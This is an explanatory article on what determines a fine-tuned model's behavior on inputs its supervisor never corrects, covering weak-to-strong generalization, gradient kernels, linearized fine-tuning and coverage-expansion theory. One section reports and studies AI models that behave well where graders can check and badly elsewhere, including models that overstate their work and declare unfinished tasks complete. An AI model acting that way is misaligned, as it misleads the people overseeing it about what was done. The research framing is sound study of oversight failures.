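# What determines a fine-tuned model's behavior on inputs that receive no corrective gradient

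## What it means for an input to receive no corrective gradient

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from a large body of general data. Someone supplies right answers, or scores, for a set of inputs, and the training procedure corrects the model until its outputs agree with them. Nobody can do this for every input, because some are too hard to judge, some cost too much to label, and most never come up during training. The model still responds to these inputs, and its responses depend on its earlier training and on the corrections it received for other inputs.

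### Labels, losses and gradients

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, which teaches it grammar, facts and skills. Its *pretrained prior* is the behavior and internal representations it has before the fine-tuning in question. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples. Each pairs an input with either a label, which is the answer the model should give, or a reward, which is a score for the answer it gave. The person or model that provides the labels or rewards is the *supervisor*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

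A loss function turns the disagreement between the student's output and the label into a single number. The gradient gives, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Training with rewards instead raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers the probability of answers that scored badly. Both kinds of update depend on what the supervisor can tell apart.

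A *corrective gradient* is the part of an update that comes from an input's own label or reward and pushes the model toward the desired behavior on that input. We call an input *checked* if it gets a corrective gradient and *unchecked* otherwise.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

An experimenter studying unchecked inputs has to know where the supervisor goes wrong, which is hard when the supervisor is the best judge available. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a deliberately weak supervisor. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on true labels, as a ceiling for comparison. The setup stands in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

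The standard measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over that supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues found roughly this PGR on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. On reward modeling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

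In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later worked with two small open models and a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

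This setup is useful here because the experimenter has both the true labels and the supervisor's. The experimenter can therefore inspect the supervisor's *blind spot*, the set of inputs on which it cannot distinguish good behavior from bad, and the student's behavior on those inputs.

### What one label does to one answer

Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. The student's last layer produces a single number z, the logit, and its probability of yes is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means p = 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 means p = 0.9. The label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or something in between if the supervisor reports a degree of confidence (a soft label). The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

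L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiply the two and the awkward factor cancels:

dL/dz = p − y

The gradient on the logit is the gap between the prediction and the label. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the same result for any number of classes and treats the gap as a force with a size and a direction.

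Suppose the right answer is yes and the student already gives it probability p = 0.9. A label of 1 gives a gradient of −0.1, so descent raises the logit slightly. A label of 0 gives a gradient of 0.9, which lowers the logit and is nine times as large. A label of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.4. If each step has size 1 and acts on the logit alone, repeated training on the 0.5 label lowers p from 0.90 to 0.86, then to 0.81, and on toward 0.5, with the logit changing less at each step. The gradient is zero at p = 0.5 and changes sign below it, which would push p back up. A label of 0.5 can therefore make a confident student uncertain, but it cannot by itself make the student confident of the opposite answer.

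Hard labels from a coin flip give the same gradient on average, since half of them give −0.1 and half give 0.9, for a mean of 0.4. This requires many such labels on similar inputs, because a large student trained repeatedly on a small set may memorize the individual flips and end up confidently wrong on about half of them. The coin also has to be fair. A supervisor that answers yes to 80% of the questions it does not understand, whatever the truth, pulls the student toward p = 0.8 on all of them, which favors the wrong answer whenever the correct one is no.

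Soft labels near 0.5 also occur in practice. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained students by cross-entropy on a weak model's confidence that one reply was more harmless than another. When the weak model favored neither reply, the student's label was near 0.5.

### Five cases

"Lack of correction" can refer to several different situations. In the table, the right answer is always yes, and the student starts at p = 0.9 except in the row for a fitted label. The table shows only the effect of the input's own label.

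| Situation | Gradient on the logit | Where p ends up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | none | no push | unchecked |
| Label unrelated to the right answer (fair coin) | 0.4 on average | 0.5 | unchecked |
| Systematically wrong label | 0.9 | toward 0 | unchecked, and trained toward the error |
| Correct label, already fitted (p = 0.99) | −0.01 | stays near 1 | checked |
| Input never seen in training | none | no push | unchecked |

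A correct label that the student has already fitted is easy to mistake for a missing one, since both gradients are close to zero. The difference appears when something disturbs the answer. If training on other examples knocks p from 0.99 down to 0.6, the gradient from the correct label grows from −0.01 to −0.4 and pushes the answer back. An unlabeled input has no such restoring force. (The protection lasts only while the example stays in the training mix. Once the trainer drops it, the input is unchecked like any other.)

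Neither an unlabeled input nor one absent from training contributes a gradient through a label, but the unlabeled input can still affect training in other ways. Burns and colleagues gave their reward models extra training on the text of conversations and replies, without showing which replies people preferred. That alone raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 percentage points. An input that never appears in training can't be used this way, and most inputs a deployed model receives are of this kind. In a chess experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The forum post *Narrow finetuning is different* explains more generally that the loss doesn't include behavior outside the fine-tuning data, so odd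 or harmful behavior that the loss would normally prevent can arise there.

An *uninformative label* is one that does not depend on which answer is right. It produces a gradient, sometimes a large one, but that gradient does not consistently point toward the truth. Random rewards are the counterpart in reinforcement learning. Labels with random errors can still be informative. If a supervisor mislabels a random 30% of examples, the average label on a yes question is 0.7 and p settles at 0.7, which still means yes, so the student can end up more accurate than its labels.

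An input with a systematically wrong label counts as unchecked under the definition, because no gradient pushes the student toward the wanted answer. But the gradient keeps pushing the student toward the wrong answer even after its probability passes 0.5, and fades only as the student comes to agree with the label. Missing correction therefore explains very little when the student gets such an input wrong, because the student learned the mistake from the labels.

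Burns and colleagues tested this difference by holding the accuracy of the labels fixed and varying the kind of error. They took the internal features that a language model computes for science questions and built weak supervisors that saw only some of them. A student that saw all the features could reproduce such a supervisor exactly, and was hardly more accurate than it. When they instead trained the student on true labels flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it did substantially better than its labels. In a more extreme version, they wrote the weak label into the prompt so the student could simply copy it, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

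A real weak supervisor usually gives labels near 0.5 on some hard questions and makes confident mistakes on others because a surface feature misleads it. In the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, a sign that they had copied some of the errors, although larger students copied fewer. It is therefore worth checking how the supervisor labeled similar inputs before attributing a student's error to a lack of correction.

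### One set of weights

The model's answer on an unchecked input can still change, because the model uses the same weights for every input. The gradient on one input's logit passes into those weights, so a step taken for that input changes the function the model computes for all inputs.

Ren shows this with handwritten digits. After a single large training step on an image of a 4, the classifier gave more probability to "4" when the input was a 9, while its prediction for a 0 barely changed. The label on the 4 was correct, but the step made the prediction for the 9 worse because the two digits look alike. A quantity called the kernel measures how strongly a step on one input changes the output on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same analysis to work out how training on one prompt shifts the response to another in language models that refuse harmless requests.

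Side effects of training on other examples can also improve a prediction. In a second experiment, Ren tracked individual examples through training, including some with wrong labels. Early on, a mislabeled example's correctly labeled neighbors moved its prediction toward the correct answer. As the student fitted those neighbors, their gradients shrank, and the example's own label pulled the prediction back toward the wrong answer. If the example had had no label, only its neighbors would have moved its prediction. A student can therefore predict more accurately on an example with no label than on one with a wrong label, even when it starts with no information about the answer.

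*Drift* is any change in behavior on unchecked inputs that comes from training on something else, whether the change is for better or worse. It can occur on inputs that are not close to the training data. *Narrow finetuning is different* reports that models fine-tuned to believe false facts sometimes mentioned them in conversations only loosely related to the subject.

### Honest where the grader can check

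*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and it also answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it to answer questions only about scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. An intricate plan then removes the diamond while the camera still shows it in place, and no human grader could tell. The model has given true answers about every scene that people could check, but it now answers that the diamond is safe, even though it had to account for the tampering to predict the camera image correctly.

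A student shows *selective misbehavior* when it behaves well where its supervisor can judge and badly in the supervisor's blind spot. There are two broad explanations. On the *strategic account*, the student represents what the supervisor can judge and uses this to behave well where a lapse would show. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether strong models might deliberately make mistakes in areas that they know and their weak supervisors do not, and they propose a deception score to measure it. On the *uncorrected-error account*, errors remain or arise in the blind spot because nothing there corrects them. For example, the student may have begun with errors everywhere, and training on the supervisor's labels removed only those the supervisor could see. This account does not require the student to represent the supervisor, but both accounts can produce the same pattern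 of right and wrong answers.

The diamond example also contains a case that fits neither account neatly. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that translates what it knows into human terms with a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the labels are never wrong, both fit the training data equally well, so the loss favors neither. If the labels contain even one human mistake, the loss favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The simulator does represent the supervisor's beliefs, as the strategic account requires, but it need not aim to hide anything.

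Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes long working sessions in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, skipped the harder parts and declared unfinished tasks complete. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Redwood Research attributes the behavior mainly to how graders score hard-to-check work during reinforcement learning, and doubts that coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage cause it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect something similar wherever human judgment is systematically flawed. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice, even without scheming. In both accounts, the grader not only fails to correct work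 that merely looks good but also rewards it. Redwood Research adds that when a user asked whether the model had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The model could therefore retrieve this information when asked, but it is unclear whether it was using it when it declared the task complete.

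## How training on checked inputs changes answers on unchecked ones

For a small training step, a formula gives how much a correction on one input changes the student's answer to another. If the student behaves almost linearly during fine-tuning, a second formula gives its final answers. Neither formula uses a label for the unchecked input.

### The effect of one step

Let f(x) be the number the student outputs for input x, such as a logit. Let g(x) be the gradient of that output, rather than of the loss, with respect to the weights. With the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)², one descent step on x changes the weights θ by

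Δθ = η (y − f(x)) g(x)

where η is the learning rate, or step size. To find the effect at another input x', multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity of f(x') to that weight, and add up the products:

Δf(x') ≈ η K(x', x) (y − f(x)), where K(x', x) = g(x') · g(x)

When the kernel K is positive, the answer at x' moves in the same direction as the answer at x. When K is negative, the two move in opposite directions, and when it is zero, the answer at x' does not change. The approximation omits terms of order η². Under cross-entropy, the formula for the logit is the same, except that the error is y − p.

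This formula does not include the right answer at x'. If the learning rate is 0.1, the kernel 0.5 and the error at x is 2, then f(x') rises by 0.1, whether or not that brings it closer to the right answer. The formula is also the same for true and false labels, since y is whatever the supervisor supplied. A wrong label at x therefore affects similar inputs in the same way as a correct one.

Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, proved a version for any number of classes. The kernel becomes a matrix, because an update to one class's logit can change the logits of the others, and a second matrix converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. The analysis is more complicated for language models because an answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on the ones before it. Ren uses a separate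 kernel for every pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* simplifies the problem by analyzing only the first token of the response.

### Where training ends

Suppose now that g(x) keeps its pretrained value throughout fine-tuning. The student is then a linear function of its weights:

f(x) = f₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where f₀ is the pretrained student and θ₀ its weights. Every step adds some multiple of a checked input's gradient to the weights, so the total change is a weighted sum of those gradients. The change at any x' is therefore a weighted sum of the kernels between x' and the checked inputs. If training continues until the student fits every label, only one set of weightings works, and solving for it gives

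f(x') = f₀(x') + K(x', X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here X is the list of checked inputs and y is the list of their labels. K(X, X) is the table of kernels among the checked inputs, and K(x', X) is the row of kernels between x' and each checked input. K(X, X) must have an inverse, which it does as long as no checked input's gradient is a linear combination of the others'.

The final answer at an unchecked input x' is the pretrained answer plus a correction. The correction uses the pretrained student's errors on the checked inputs, y − f₀(X), which the kernel transfers to x'. The inverse in the middle prevents double counting, so two nearly identical checked inputs don't move the answer at x' twice as far as one would.

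By the same formula, if the labels are correct, the error left at x' is the original error there minus the transferred correction. Training on the checked inputs therefore removes a mistake at x' only to the extent that the student's mistakes on those inputs, carried over by the kernel, match it. If the pretrained student was already right on every checked input, training changes none of its answers, and its mistakes on unchecked inputs remain.

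Training transfers less to unchecked inputs when it stops early or penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) expresses this by adding a constant to the diagonal of K(X, X), which shrinks the correction. Its formula also leaves out f₀, so it assumes the student's output starts at zero.

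### A student with two weights

For example, suppose a student has no hidden layers and computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient g(x) is x, so the kernel is the dot product of two inputs. The linear formula is exact because this kernel never changes. Pretraining has left the weights at (−1, 1). The right answer is positive for every input, and the only checked input is (1, 0), with target +1.

At the start, the student outputs −1 on the checked input (1, 0), an error of 2. Each step changes only the first weight, because the input's second entry is zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight goes from −1 to 0, then to 0.5, then to 0.75, and on toward 1. Training ends at weights (1, 1).

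| Input | Kernel with (1, 0) | Output before | Output after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | corrected by its own label |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays right |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | stays wrong |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.4 | repaired |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 | broken |

Each change in the table equals the kernel times 2, where 2 is the original error on the checked input. The student now gets (−0.8, 0.6) wrong, although it got it right before training. This happened even though every label was correct and the student has no representation of what its supervisor can check. Someone who tested the student only on (1, 0) would miss the new error and conclude that training had worked.

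The model could have fit the label without the damage. Weights of (1, 2) would also give +1 on the checked input, and they would give positive answers on both (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Gradient descent does not reach these weights because no step changes the second weight.

A second checked input fixes this. Suppose the supervisor also labels (−0.8, 0.6) with target +1. The student already outputs 1.4 there, so at first this label lowers the output slightly. Once the correction on (1, 0) has brought the output there below 1, the second label starts to raise it, and the only way to satisfy both labels is to raise the second weight. Training ends with weights (1, 3). The output at (0.8, 0.6) is then 2.6. The output rises from 1 to 3 at (0, 1) but falls from −1 to −3 at (0, −1). A student of this form always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so no set of labels could make it right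 everywhere.

### How close fine-tuning comes to being linear

In a real network, g(x) depends on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. The formula for the end state is accurate only if the kernel changes little.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The tasks included CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, which involves judging whether a text is positive or negative. They added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, varied its strength, and compared each fine-tuned model with a linearized copy. The table gives some of their results. The divergence is KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are and is zero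 when they agree.

| Task | Penalty strength | Distance the weights moved | Divergence from the linearized copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty brought the model closer to its linearized copy with almost no loss of accuracy, but a gap remained. If the SST-2 divergence of 0.43 is a per-example average in natural-log units, it is about the divergence between a prediction of 95% and one of 54%. The trend was uneven: divergence on SST-2 was highest (0.58) at a penalty of 0.1 rather than at zero.

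Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the gap between the two models. The bound grows with training time and assumes squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient. More importantly, the bound covers only training inputs, not unchecked ones. The results support the claim that a penalty can keep fine-tuning fairly close to linear, which is more modest than the claim in the paper's title. The researchers note that ordinary fine-tuning, without the penalty, is not always this close to linear.

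Their kernel was still informative. Before training, they computed it on only 32 examples per task and looked at its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When they trained one particular set of weights on four tasks, ranking the tasks from lowest to highest condition number also ranked them from highest to lowest accuracy. But four tasks is a small sample, and accuracy on a task's own test set is weak evidence about behavior on inputs unlike the training data.

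Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, make the weaker assumption that the inputs an example influences most at the start remain the ones it influences most later, even if the kernel changes. In the handwritten-digit experiments that Ren describes, the size of the kernel changed a great deal over 1,000 passes through the data, but the ranking of digits by how strongly they affected one another stayed fairly stable after about the first 30. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland as having confirmed the weaker assumption for language models. It also suggests that influences during fine-tuning resemble those during pretraining, but only as a reasonable hypothesis.

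For language models, Ren fine-tuned the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies. For 500 of the prompts, Ren also tracked the probability of replies that were not the training target:

- Rephrasings of the target became more likely at first and less likely later.
- Scrambled, ungrammatical replies became less likely from the start.
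- The target reply to a different training prompt became steadily more likely, even though it did not answer the question.

Ren explains the pattern by two opposing effects. The kernel raises replies similar to the target, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one pushes other replies down. As the student fits the target, its error shrinks, which weakens the first effect, and the rephrasings begin to fall. The mismatched reply gets an extra lift because the student is also learning it as the answer to the prompt it belongs to. Ren suggests that this could produce some hallucinations, in which a model gives a phrase from one context as the answer in another. The pattern is good evidence that the one-step formula predicts directions, since simply learning that the target is right would give no reason to expect a rise in the answer to a different question. Ren did not compute final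 answers from the kernel and compare them with the real ones, so the result does not test whether the formula predicts the end state.

The end-state formula can fail after a small change to the two-weight student. Give the student a hidden unit h(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and an output f(x) = a · h(x), and start from a = 2 and b = (−0.5, 0.5). Its initial answers are the same as in the first example, but the kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is now b₁b₂, which starts at −0.25 because the hidden unit responds to these two inputs in opposite directions. The linear formula predicts that repairing (1, 0) will lower the output at (0, 1) from 1 to 0.88. When training runs in small steps, the output at (0, 1) instead dips to 0.97 and then returns to 1. The formula misses this return because it uses the kernel computed at the start, whereas b₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5 during training and the kernel changes sign.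 In a large network, many features can change like this at once. Ren accepts that such effects can matter over long training and expects the first-order formula to dominate only over short stretches.

To first order, a gradient step on example A changes the loss on example B by as much as a step on B changes the loss on A, since both changes depend on the same dot product of gradients. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) tested for this symmetry in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned a small image classifier on one image of a handwritten digit at a time and measured the effect on every other image. The influences were roughly symmetric and strongest between images of the same digit. When they repeated the test with invented facts on Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, the influences were generally asymmetric. Either the steps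 were too large for the first-order formula to hold, or something else in the training procedure broke the symmetry.

After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A", which contradicts those facts, as "A is bigger than C", which follows from them. A training example's influence depended heavily on shared words and only weakly on shared meaning. The model handled the same facts much better when the researchers put them in the prompt. Training on one example at a time is an extreme case, and Matelsky and colleagues suggest that larger datasets partly make up for the problem. Still, a correction may affect inputs that share its wording without reaching every input that shares its meaning.

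The kernel is a reasonable guide to which unchecked answers will change, and in which direction, during brief fine-tuning, but it is much less reliable for calculating the final answers.

### Coverage expansion

Another way to reason about final answers does not depend on the path training takes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a supervisor that labels some inputs and abstains on the rest. The paper calls the labeled inputs "covered" and the others "uncovered", and it calls a student's success on uncovered inputs "coverage expansion". In its running example, a crude rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

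The theory needs three definitions:

- The *neighborhood* of an input is a set of inputs that resemble it, such as the paraphrases of a review. If A is a neighbor of B, then B is a neighbor of A.
- A student is *robust* at an input if it gives the same answer to the input and all its neighbors.
- *Expansion* with constants c and q means that any relevant group of uncovered inputs has enough covered neighbors. If the group makes up a fraction u of the uncovered inputs, and u is more than q, then its neighbors must make up more than c × u of the covered ones.

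Consider only inputs whose true answer is the same, say positive reviews. The supervisor mislabels a fraction α of the covered ones, with α below one half. Suppose for now that the student is robust everywhere and gets a fraction ε of the uncovered reviews wrong. Those mistakes have neighbors among the correctly labeled reviews, at least a fraction cε of them, and robustness forces the student to get these wrong too. There it disagrees with the labels. The uncovered reviews it gets right have neighbors among the mislabeled ones, at least c(1 − ε) of them. The student gets these right, so it disagrees with the labels there as well. Let d be the fraction of covered reviews on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. Adding up the two kinds of disagreement gives

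d ≥ (1 − α) cε + α c(1 − ε)

and rearranging gives a limit on the student's uncovered errors:

ε ≤ (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

A student that fits the labels well cannot make many mistakes on the uncovered inputs, because each one would force other mistakes on inputs where the labels would reveal them.

The full theorem allows for a fraction r of uncovered inputs at which the student is not robust, and for groups too small to expand:

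ε ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) r + max(q, (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

It assumes that two kinds of groups expand with the same c and q. Groups of uncovered inputs on which some possible student is robust and wrong must expand to the correctly labeled inputs, and groups on which some possible student is robust and right must expand to the mislabeled ones. It also requires d + r to be less than c(1 − q − α), so the student has to fit the labels reasonably well and be robust at most uncovered inputs. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that merely agree with most neighbors of most inputs, but it requires a stricter form of expansion.

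The limit on the student's errors depends heavily on c. For example, if α = 0.1, q = r = 0, and d = 0.14, the student errs on at most 5% of uncovered inputs when c = 1 and at most 22.5% when c = 0.5. As c approaches zero, the theorem stops applying because uncovered inputs have hardly any covered neighbors.

Lang and colleagues tried this on the film reviews, training a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model that they kept from using the two cue words. On uncovered negative reviews, the theory's upper bound on the error was 37%, and the worst of five trained students had an error of 16%. On uncovered positive reviews, the bound was 33% and the worst error was 29%. Guessing would give an error of about 50%, so training on reviews with the cue words had helped on reviews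 without them.

A different student trained on the same labels can fail completely on uncovered reviews. A student that only counts words can fit every label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, which leaves it no basis for classifying an uncovered review. It also isn't robust, since removing one word from a review can change its answer, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. The results differ because the two students represent the reviews differently, and SentenceBERT's representation came from pretraining.

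The same reasoning applies to covered inputs with wrong labels, which also count as unchecked. The rule mislabeled 11% of the covered negative reviews, while the student got at most 4% of those reviews wrong. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. A companion theorem had limited the student's error rate to 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones, correctly indicating that the student would improve on its labels for negative reviews but might not for positive ones.

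These tests are seriously limited as a model of a blind spot because measuring expansion requires true answers for the uncovered inputs, which the researchers had but a supervisor with a real blind spot would lack. It also requires finding the group of inputs that expands least, which takes too much computation to do exactly. Lang and colleagues searched for this group by retraining on random samples, so the true expansion could be lower than they measured, which would weaken the guarantee.

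### Inputs with both easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask which training inputs make this kind of transfer possible. They split each input into easy features, which the weak supervisor can use, and hard features, which only the student can use. Some inputs contain only easy features, some only hard ones, and some both. They call inputs with both kinds overlap points, and the share of the data made up of these points the overlap density.

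The supervisor accurately labels overlap points, which contain both an easy and a hard pattern, because it can use the easy one. The student can learn from these labels how the hard pattern relates to the answer. It can then answer inputs that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor has no pattern it can use. In film reviews, an overlap point might say "horrible" and also describe the plot sarcastically. A student that learns from such reviews how sarcasm relates to the verdict can then judge sarcastic reviews that don't say "horrible".

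The kernel gives the same result for a linear student. An input with only easy features and an input with only hard features have a dot product of zero, so training on the first doesn't change the student's output on the second. An overlap point shares hard features with the second input, so their dot product can be nonzero, and training on the overlap point can then correct the student's output on the second input. The supervisor's labels on hard-only inputs are uninformative because its confidence there is exactly 0.5 in this simple model. Shin and colleagues also adapted the theorem of Lang and colleagues to this setting. Their version gives a tighter bound on the student's error on hard-only inputs when those inputs have more correctly labeled overlap neighbors.

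The first test of the mechanism was a simulation with 100 easy-only inputs, 100 hard-only inputs and a growing number of overlap points. As predicted, the student's advantage over the supervisor was largest on hard-only inputs. On easy-only inputs, noisy labels at first made the student worse than the supervisor, but it caught up as overlap points were added.

In real data nobody knows in advance which inputs are overlap points, so Shin and colleagues estimated them. They first classed inputs on which the weak model had low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they classed those that most resembled the hard-only inputs as overlap points. With Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama3 8B as student, they varied the share of overlap points in the training data on 19 datasets. The student generally improved as the share rose. It did worse than its supervisor where usable overlap points were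 scarce or hard to identify. With more of them it roughly matched the supervisor or did slightly better, and with enough of them it came close to a student trained on true labels.

Part of this improvement may simply come from more accurate labels. The method counts an input as an overlap point only if the weak model is confident about it, and confident labels are more often right, so raising the share of overlap points also tends to raise label accuracy. The simulation is better evidence for the mechanism because it shows where the gains occur. In the language-model experiments, the researchers also trained only a linear classifier on the student's frozen features, so the features could not change as they do in full fine-tuning. They justify this by citing Burns and colleagues, who observed that the two methods often give similar results.

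If the mechanism holds more widely, a trainer can improve a model's answers on inputs the supervisor can't judge, without labeling any of them, by collecting more inputs that the supervisor can judge and that also contain the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues built a procedure that tries several data sources and draws more from those with the highest estimated share of these overlap points. On two datasets, one of product reviews and one of questions about dialogues, it could beat drawing from the sources at random. They caution that the procedure does not always help, and that there may be no improvement to find where overlap points are very rare. A lack of overlap might also explain why training on easy chess puzzles improved answers to the hardest ones so little in Burns and colleagues' experiment, if easy puzzles seldom contain the patterns that hard puzzles require.

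## What the pretrained model contributes

In the formula for a student's final answers, pretraining supplies the default answer on an unchecked input and the kernel, which determines which checked inputs count as similar to that input. The default can be good when the kernel is bad, or the reverse, so fine-tuning may easily correct a wrong default or change a right one to a wrong answer.

The default answer matters most when the training examples provide little information about other inputs. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model had to give the identifier codes of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled answers at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common, and counted a term as latently known if the right code ever came up. After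 fine-tuning, the model gave the right code for only 5.8% of the terms it had not trained on. The rate was negligible for the 338 of these terms that were not latently known. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have raised the probability of codes that pretraining had already made possible.

### Facts that support new learning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of a model's facts help it learn something new. To test this, they needed new facts that the model can't have seen before but could work out from old ones, so they relabeled existing facts. For example, the relation between a place and its continent links Paris to Europe and Tokyo to Asia. Replacing each continent with a random animal, with crab for Europe and zebra for Asia, creates a new relation that links Paris to crab and Tokyo to zebra.

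They fine-tuned models on the new labels for some places, without mentioning continents or the relabeling, and tested them on other places. Munich has no label in training, but a model can still answer "crab" if it groups Munich with Paris. (The prompts presented the animals as emblems in a novel, so the models weren't learning falsehoods about real places.) The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured two properties of each original relation:

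- *Linear readability* is how accurately a linear classifier, called a probe, can pick out the original answer from the model's internal representation of the subject. They scored the probe on subjects it had not seen and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common answer.
- *Recall* is how accurately the model itself completes a prompt for the original fact, such as "Paris is located in".

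After 20 passes through the data, every model labeled every training subject correctly. Accuracy on held-out subjects differed between relations, and linear readability predicted the differences better than recall did. The table shows the range of correlations across the 11 models.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with held-out accuracy | After controlling for the other measure |
|---|---|---|
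| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 means that linear readability accounts for about 76% to 85% of the variance between relations in held-out accuracy. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze simultaneously controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. Using animals as labels made little difference, since labels from 13 other categories of noun gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 on the smallest model.

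Recall predicts held-out accuracy, but largely because the relations that models recall well also tend to be linearly readable. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the recall prompt is about location and the new prompt isn't. A language model reads from left to right, so in "Paris is located in" it forms its representation of "Paris" before it reads the rest. If that representation already separates European places from Asian ones, training can attach a new label to the whole group. If the model works out the continent only after reading "is located in", it can recall the continent perfectly and still fail to use it in a prompt about emblems.

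The probe also helped predict the models' mistakes. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia, so Mehri and Schütze translated each of 37,571 wrong labels back into the original answer it stood for. They then divided the credit for each error among the explanations that had named that answer. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe accounts for only about a fifth of the errors, but that is enough to show mistakes on unchecked inputs aren't random. A student tends to give a subject the label of whichever group the subject's pretrained representation resembles.

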